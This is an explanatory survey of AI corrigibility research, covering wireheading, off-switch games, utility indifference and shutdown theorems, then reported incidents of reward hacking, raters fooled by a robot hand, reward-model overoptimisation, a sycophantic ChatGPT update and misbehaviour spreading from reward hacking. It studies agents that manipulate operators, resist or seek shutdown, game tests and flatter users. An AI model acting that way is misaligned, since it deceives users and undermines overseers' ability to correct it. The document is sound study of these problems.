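Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might interfere with whatever judges its work predates his exchange with Barnett and can be stated mathematically. From 2010 onwards, researchers modelled several quick fixes formally and worked out the consequences. Each proof shows that a model fails or succeeds under stated assumptions, and most of the later disputes have been about those assumptions.

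### Rewarding good behaviour

A trainer who rewards a machine for behaving well has to deliver the reward somehow, perhaps along a wire or as a number in a file. A machine is wireheading when it takes control of this reward signal instead of doing what the trainer wanted to encourage.

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* modelled this with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent takes an action and gives the box a program, which can rewrite everything the agent is about to see, including its reward. The agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power.

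Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to report a reward of 1, it can expect at least p. If it doesn't, it can expect r when there is a box and at most 1 when there isn't, which comes to pr + (1 − p) at most. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

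p > pr + (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 for honest work will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that it has one. If it expects 0.9, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. A higher reward for honest work delays wireheading but doesn't prevent it, because the threshold stays below 100 per cent unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

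Ring and Orseau then considered agents with goals other than reward. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations will have the box display them, as long as this is quicker than bringing them about. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly will use the box to show itself a sequence that is trivial to predict. Only the agent that seeks knowledge, by ruling out as many theories of its environment as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because observations it makes up teach it nothing about the world.

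They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design for a general AI. This is an odd recommendation for anyone who wants a helpful machine, because the agent works as designed but is designed to learn about the world, including people, rather than to help them.

In a second model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a delusion box, which lets it report perfect rewards to itself, already gets the highest possible reward at every step, so it can lose only the code that keeps the box running. Ring and Orseau argued that in a simple case it would behave exactly like an agent whose sole aim was to survive. They suggested that a goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. They called most of these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because they didn't have full proofs for all of them.

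Daniel Dewey drew a more general conclusion the same year in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents that try to maximise expected reward, and people don't have that goal. His alternative was an agent that is unsure which utility function is the right one and treats its experience as evidence. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains how it decides, using a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone considers each possible future history h and each candidate utility function U, and scores an action as

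Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over utility functions. A history includes the drone's own actions. If the drone faked a photograph of a delivered sandwich, the history would contain the faking, and a sensible utility function would give it no credit.

The weak point is P(U | h), because the drone judges each future by the values it would have learned in that future. Suppose that, as far as the drone knows, its owner is equally likely to want lunch at home, which would score 10, or at the office, which would score 8 because the sandwich gets cold on the way. Asking a neutral question gives an expected score of 9, while asking a leading question that always gets the answer "home" gives 10. The drone will therefore ask the leading question unless its learning rule corrects for such questions.

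Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn their values have a motive to manipulate what they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model, so that it would gain nothing by changing its own inputs.

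### An agent that doesn't care about its off switch

Armstrong originally devised indifference for a cruder purpose. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so.

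The correction works on a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if the result is 1. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U(E₁) be their average utility if the result is 1, and U(E₀) their average utility if it is 0. For each world in which the result is 1, the AI replaces its utility u with

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

If the AI expects 100 from surviving and 0 from exploding, the correction adds 100 to every world in which it explodes. Armstrong proved that, before the event, an agent with this correction makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion. The correction is attractive largely because people can apply it without understanding u. But Armstrong warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might not preserve the correction, or might undermine it in some other way.

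MIRI's researchers then worked with Armstrong on an ordinary off switch. When MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the result that October, it described corrigibility as a new problem area. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, change it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked for a utility function that makes an agent do five things:

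1. Shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. Have no incentive to prevent the press.
3. Have no incentive to cause the press.
4. Build other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The paper "Corrigibility" rejected the idea of penalizing an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. Such an agent would still want to mislead its programmers and would search for a way that didn't count as deception. The paper compared using these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

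A small example shows why the payoff for shutting down matters. Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent by hiding bad news from its operators, or raise it to 90 per cent by alarming them. Either action reduces the value of its work by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each action, with the agent's choice in bold.

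| Action | Shutdown pays 0 | Shutdown pays 20 | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the operators alone | 5 | 15 | **10** |
| Hide bad news | **8.1** | 10.1 | 9 |
| Alarm the operators | 0.9 | **18.9** | 9 |

The agent tries to keep the button from being pressed if shutdown gives it no reward. With a reward of 20 for shutdown, it tries to get somebody to press the button, and would press it itself if the button were within reach.

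A fixed payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 would also make this agent behave. But if manipulation cost only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. The value of the agent's work can also change while it is running. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent that starts out indifferent, wins the lottery and now has a reason to stay on. They therefore recalculated the payoff for every action a the agent might take first. If U_N is the normal utility function and U_S is one that rewards shutting down, the agent receives U_S + f(a) when somebody presses the button, where

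f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

This makes the agent's expected value the same whether or not the operators press the button. That value is 10 if the agent leaves them alone and 9 if it manipulates them, so the agent won't give up any value to change the chance of a press.

The same fact makes the agent behave badly in other ways. Suppose it has to write software for heavy construction machinery. If the software ignores the button, the agent's work is worth 10. Software that obeys the button takes slightly more effort, so the work is worth 9.99. U_S might give a score of −1,000 for machinery that keeps running after the button is pressed. The correction then adds 1,010, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, and it writes the software that ignores the button.

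The indifferent agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10. The correction makes the pressed cases worth 10 too, so the agent prefers to build the arm. It acts as though pressing the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

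Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second fault, but that the first was more fundamental to the method. Even defining shutdown was difficult. An AI partway through constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of the controls immediately, but if it were told to dismantle everything it had started building, parts of the AI might keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open".

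Other researchers have been willing to accept an agent that seeks shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 design by Martin and colleagues in which every state gives a negative reward except shutdown, which gives zero. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) presents this tendency as a tripwire, because an AI that learned to escape human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and his co-authors had warned that an agent unable to press its own shutdown button might deliberately do something harmful so that people would shut it down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it appears.

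### A robot that is unsure what people want

Another quick fix is to make the machine unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to listen. Soares and colleagues had already found this unsatisfactory. They imagined an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

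Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues were much more hopeful in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot has a plan worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. Its goal is to do whatever is best for her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to her.

If the human knows U and decides correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0). Whatever U is, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0, so the same is true on average:

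E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by waiting, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad. Unlike an indifferent agent, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, and it has no reason to press the switch itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game strictly prefers to wait whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

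The proof assumes that the human makes no mistakes. If she chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the example, and the robot does better to act at once if e is above 0.4. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if she makes mistakes less than 5 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as in this example, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is.

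Sometimes a machine ought not to defer to a person who wants to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a machine more capable than the people who run it might reasonably see every adult as equally unfit to switch it off.

Their general result covers a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

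Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows a plan of a given value, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The variance σ² measures the robot's uncertainty. As the robot learns what she wants, σ² shrinks and the robot has less reason to listen to her. Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but in simulations this made it less useful, especially when it had many options.

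*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that assuming a normal distribution and this pattern of human error is typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side have private information. A robot helping a perfectly rational human may then do best by avoiding shutdown, because the human might stop a plan that the robot has good reason to think she would want. Giving the two sides more information doesn't reliably help, since it can make the robot defer to the human more often or less often.

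A more basic objection is that the designers have to get the robot's uncertainty right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if they make a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct.

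In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign where they meant a minus. The faulty robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. It is just as uncertain about θ as a correctly programmed robot, but it prefers the risky action to the safe one either way, so nothing the human says changes its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of games, and each of these costs 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can gain more than 2, the human would do better never to switch the robot on.

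An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to stop. Carey tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order | Works: the human can expect 0.9 per game |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | The faulty robot avoids it |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Sound and faulty robots both shut down, and the human gets nothing |
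| Make shutting down worth as much as carrying on | Works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, and fails if it brings a small gain |

The hard-wired rule that people on the mailing lists proposed in 1999 is the repair that succeeds, because the robot in that game can't bypass it.

A mistaken prior, meaning the beliefs the robot starts with, causes the same problem. In the earlier example, suppose the designers left out the possibility that the plan is worth −10. The robot is then certain that the plan is worth +10, so acting and waiting are both worth 10 and it gains nothing by asking. If the human has even a 1 per cent chance of pressing the switch by mistake, acting is better. Pressing the switch can't change the robot's mind, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it explains the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at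 zero. The robot will attribute the press to human error.

Carey argued that people want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on a flawless prior and reward function. He recommended a small, simple shutdown module whose code somebody could verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought this was feasible but didn't build one.

Even a robot that considers the right set of possible goals may not be able to tell which one a person has. Somebody who fills a kettle might want tea or coffee. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is among the best for two different goals, a robot that sees even a perfectly rational person take it cannot be certain of the person's true goal. If filling the kettle is the only sensible first step for tea but one of two equally good first steps for coffee, a robot that thought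 the goals equally likely ends up 67 per cent confident of tea. The paper studies a remedy in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets them with that in mind. Under certain conditions this leads to the best possible result, but the person has to adapt as well as the robot.

### Listing most of what matters

Designers might also try to write down as much as they can of what people want and hope that the omissions are minor. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when this fails. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another.

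Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement. The amounts below are invented, but each row satisfies the limit.

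| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Score on the stated goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the true value rise together at first, as with the bottle factory. The system then reduces diversity and wellbeing for smaller and smaller gains in revenue and engagement.

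The loss in this example stops at the last row, because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. Under a different constraint, the loss may be unbounded. Suppose revenue x and wellbeing y both start at 0 and must satisfy eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The system can raise revenue to about 0.690 by cutting wellbeing to −5, and to about 0.693 by cutting it to −100. A system that maximizes only revenue will give up those last 95 points of wellbeing for about 0.003 more revenue.

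Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two main conditions, a robot that optimises any fixed, incomplete list of the attributes a person cares about will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the list must be able to fall low enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designers leave out and however the robot searches.

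The theorem assumes that nobody intervenes, that the robot keeps going until it can do no better, and that everything people care about competes for the same resources. If an omitted attribute doesn't compete with the listed ones, the robot has no reason to reduce it. The result also doesn't imply that an incomplete goal is harmful when a weak system pursues it for a while. In the table, for example, the designers would have gained if the robot had stopped at the second row.

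The same model also has some cases that turn out well. For example, if the robot has to leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, any improvement in the listed ones is a real improvement. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected that it would remain difficult to make a robot preserve attributes that nobody has named.

People can also keep revising the list, at each stage naming the attributes that would add the most value for the resources used. For the website, these are revenue and engagement at the start and diversity and wellbeing in the third row. Revising the list this way guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Without the assumption about waste, the best guarantee is zero improvement, which people get by switching the robot off immediately. Revising the list while holding everything else fixed leads to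 the best possible state.

These guarantees count against the idea that any imperfect goal is fatal. But they require people to know what they value at each stage, even if they can't put it all into one goal. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, the robot must also not stop people from changing its instructions, which brings back the off-switch problem.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

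The philosopher Elliott Thornley built on the 2015 results with theorems about a wider class of agents. He wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

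An agent needs patience to do well at long projects, but the more patient it is, the more it would give up to disable the button. Suppose staying on earns an agent 1 point a day, starting tomorrow and continuing for ever. If it values each day half as much as the day before, its whole future is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1, so it would give up at most 1 point today to disable the button. If it values each day 99 per cent as much as the day before, its future is worth 99 points, and it would give up as many as 99 to disable the button.

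One of the conditions is completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. Suppose an agent that collects coins values 3 coins followed by shutdown today exactly as much as 5 coins followed by shutdown tomorrow. If tomorrow's amount rises to 6 coins, the agent must prefer tomorrow, which gives it a reason to delay its own shutdown. An agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between the two dates for a particular pair of amounts, but changing either amount alone makes it prefer one date.

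Thornley therefore proposed giving up completeness. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music usually still can't choose if one of them pays an extra £50 a year, though the money would settle the matter if the two were exactly equal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states his proposed rule, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), under which an agent prefers one history to another only if both have the same length. Such an agent prefers 6 coins to 5 if it will shut down tomorrow in either case. It has no preference between shutting down today with any number of coins and shutting down tomorrow with any number.

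Cullen and colleagues have tried to train agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the game. They reward the agent both for collecting coins and for choosing at random between shorter and longer games.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that they measure performance relative to the length of the game. Suppose a short game offers 2 coins and a long one offers 6. An agent that picks each length half the time and always collects every coin gets a perfect score on this measure, with an average of 4 coins. An agent that always prolongs the game gets 6. The measure doesn't show this difference, which is a safety tax, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Thornley could reply that some such loss is unavoidable if an agent is not to resist shutdown. But a company whose competitors don't accept the loss may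 not want to accept it either.

POST alone may also not satisfy the fourth requirement from 2015, that any other agents the system builds obey the button too. An agent with no preference about how long it runs has no obvious reason to spend effort keeping its off switch working.

Other doubts concern incomplete preferences themselves. An agent that has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A, might swap A for B and then B for the worse A. It can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down, but it then has to remember what it turned down. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), a paper on general decision theory rather than AI, proves that certain incomplete preferences conflict with the combination of two plausible principles. Under Independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't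 reverse a preference between them. Under Negative Dominance, nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. The proof applies only to preferences with a particular structure, so critics would still have to show that Thornley's agents have preferences of this kind.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours incompleteness, but for a different reason. Human preferences are incomplete, so a machine that models them as complete will get them wrong. For shutdown it proposes strict priority, meaning that no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh obeying a shutdown command, and this solves the problem in its model. The paper assumes that preferences about shutdown are simple enough for a machine of limited intelligence to understand, whereas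 Soares and colleagues thought that even defining shutdown was hard. They had also warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs", because an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

All these models assume that the agent knows when somebody has pressed the button. Working AI agents receive shutdown requests as messages, which may be forged. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests, lets the agent check a digital signature on each request. Without that check, an agent that kept working might be resisting shutdown, or it might reasonably doubt who sent the request.

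## Experiments and deployed systems: what happened when simple fixes were built

The agents in these proofs are theoretical. Since about 2016, learning systems have been capable enough for researchers to test some of the same quick fixes on them, and companies have built several of the fixes into products.

### A boat that didn't need to finish

The most famous early case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained an agent with reinforcement learning in 2016. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the agent's reward, assuming it would reflect the aim.

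The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to arrive just as they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

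This is reward hacking, scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designers did not intend. The mistake is the same as in Wiener's imagined bottle factory, but here it actually happened. Human players are already trying to win the race, so their scores give a designer little reason to notice that scoring well and winning can differ. The result is ten years old and comes from a small agent in a harmless game. It proves that a learning system can find such a loophole, but gives little evidence of how often one will. OpenAI itself wrote that imperfect proxies often work well.

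Rewarding the boat for finishing would presumably fix this particular fault, but OpenAI was more interested in general remedies. It suggested that an agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or train on many similar games and infer what their goals have in common. It also suggested human feedback, and thought a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling.

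### Rewarding what people approve of

Six months later OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to supply that feedback. The group included Paul Christiano and Shane Legg, who had both debated the problem with Yudkowsky. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them any score. The method has three steps:

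1. The agent acts, and a person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which clip is better.
2. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict the person's choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to get high scores from the reward model.

The steps run side by side, so people keep judging new behaviour as the agent learns it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two clips, the reward model's prediction that a person will prefer A is

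P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If they choose it more often, training widens the gap between the scores.

This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers of language models usually first train the model to imitate good answers. They then ask people to compare two answers to the same request, instead of two video clips.

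RLHF is close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness, but it replaces happiness with a person's choice between two examples. It also involves a maximiser, as Yudkowsky had suspected any approval-guided design would. RLHF has a practical advantage over the machine Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about, because developers generally stop using the reward model after training. The finished system doesn't keep receiving rewards for approval once deployed, and developers can discard it if they don't like the result.

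The method worked better than one would have expected from the mailing-list arguments. Simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that two hours spent writing a backflip reward by hand produced a less elegant flip. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

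The method also sometimes failed when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play and was now scoring behaviour unlike anything in its examples. Yudkowsky had described this kind of error in the smiley-face dispute, and now a real system had made it. The simple remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons during training.

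A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, but the people watching approved. The reward model had correctly learned what its raters liked, but the raters were wrong, so more comparisons would not have helped. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. That fix depended on somebody noticing that the robot wasn't holding the object, which is fairly easy with a robot hand and a ball. Similar errors would be much harder to notice in ten thousand lines of computer code or a medical argument that the rater is not qualified to check.

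### Pushing a learned reward too far

A reward model is a proxy for the quality of an answer, so a strong enough optimiser should find answers that the model scores too highly. Measuring this is expensive because people have to judge a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of answers. They then used those labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

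They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways and looked up the gold scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

The formulas they fitted use a distance d, the square root of a standard statistical measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL) of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. If R is the gain in true quality, then

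R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α determines the early improvement, and β determines how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

The table gives a worked example of best-of-n sampling with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The KL column uses the exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

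| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among ten answers captures most of the available benefit. Choosing among 60,000 requires generating 6,000 times as many answers and gives a worse result. Gao and colleagues had good reason to trust the shape of the curve, because they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

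Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. Answers that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy will then have true scores 2 points above the mean on average, and those that score 8 points above will have true scores 4 points above. Selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the true score, but by half as much. For the true score to fall, the proxy must make other kinds of error, such as greatly overrating certain unusual answers.

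Larger proxies and more data both helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, since a more capable system might find more of the proxy's mistakes, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

A common precaution is to subtract points from a language model's score as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

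Later work found the same problem in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. The paper also tests a correction for length, which models trained on preferences tend to exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

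More data allows more optimisation, but the returns shrink quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. Whichever of the two is smaller holds back the result. A developer with little data gains nothing by optimising harder, and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues went from 600 comparisons to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but √(log M) rises by only 40 per cent.

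The formula fitted their results closely. For the smallest proxy, though, plain log M accounted for 99.0 per cent of the variation and the formula for 99.2, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns.

Both studies used a gold model as the judge, where a real developer would use people. They measure how far a proxy departs from its judge, but not the judge's own mistakes. For example, the robot hand that fooled its raters would have received a high gold score.

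### The flattering ChatGPT update

Something similar happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

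A week later OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

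OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons, but the explanation is consistent with the laboratory work.

Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users' reactions to the old model. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user comparison than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

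Part of the trouble is that the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of whether people approve of it. A test can catch this kind of error only if it uses another source of information, such as an expert's judgment of whether the advice was good.

OpenAI had a working off switch, and the model did not resist its use. The company took a few days to notice the problem and act, much less than the six months Wiener gave his factory owner, though a lack of information caused the delay in both cases. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

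### Cheating on tests, and asking a model to cheat

Like the boat in the lagoon, a language model can earn reward without doing the intended task. If it is rewarded for passing a set of programming tests, it can write a program that recognises those tests and prints the expected answers. A November 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that models that learned reward hacking in training also began to misbehave in other ways, and that rewording the training instructions substantially reduced this spread.

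*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that rewords training prompts to ask the model to misbehave. Suppose the training data contains programming problems with fake solutions that work only on the visible test. A model trained on them learns to write fake solutions when somebody asks for a program. Finding and removing every fake solution may be expensive or impossible, so the developers add a sentence to each problem saying that the program should pass the given test and fail on everything else. The fake solution now follows the instructions, so training on it is less likely to teach the model to cheat when nobody asks. The added sentence isn't there when people use the finished model.

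Wichers and colleagues tested this on a small model, using training data in which every solution was a cheat. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training. It could still learn from the cheats how to follow instructions and write proper code. The technique also worked against a model that agreed with users' wrong answers in arithmetic, one that relied on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and one that learned to write abusive replies from an internet forum.

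The results depend heavily on wording. In the arithmetic experiment, an instruction that began "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. As a rule of thumb, Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most reliably produces the bad behaviour before training. In the four cases where they could measure it, the correlation between how reliably an instruction did this and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90.

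A more serious worry is that the misbehaviour may remain and reappear when something cues it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*, using 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A GPT-4.1 model trained on these answers, among thousands of ordinary ones, gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question came in the same format. Adding an instruction during training about adopting an unexpected character nearly eliminated this in most of the models, but when the researchers put the instruction back after training, the rate rose to almost 100 per cent. Some of the models also gave their name as Hitler at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

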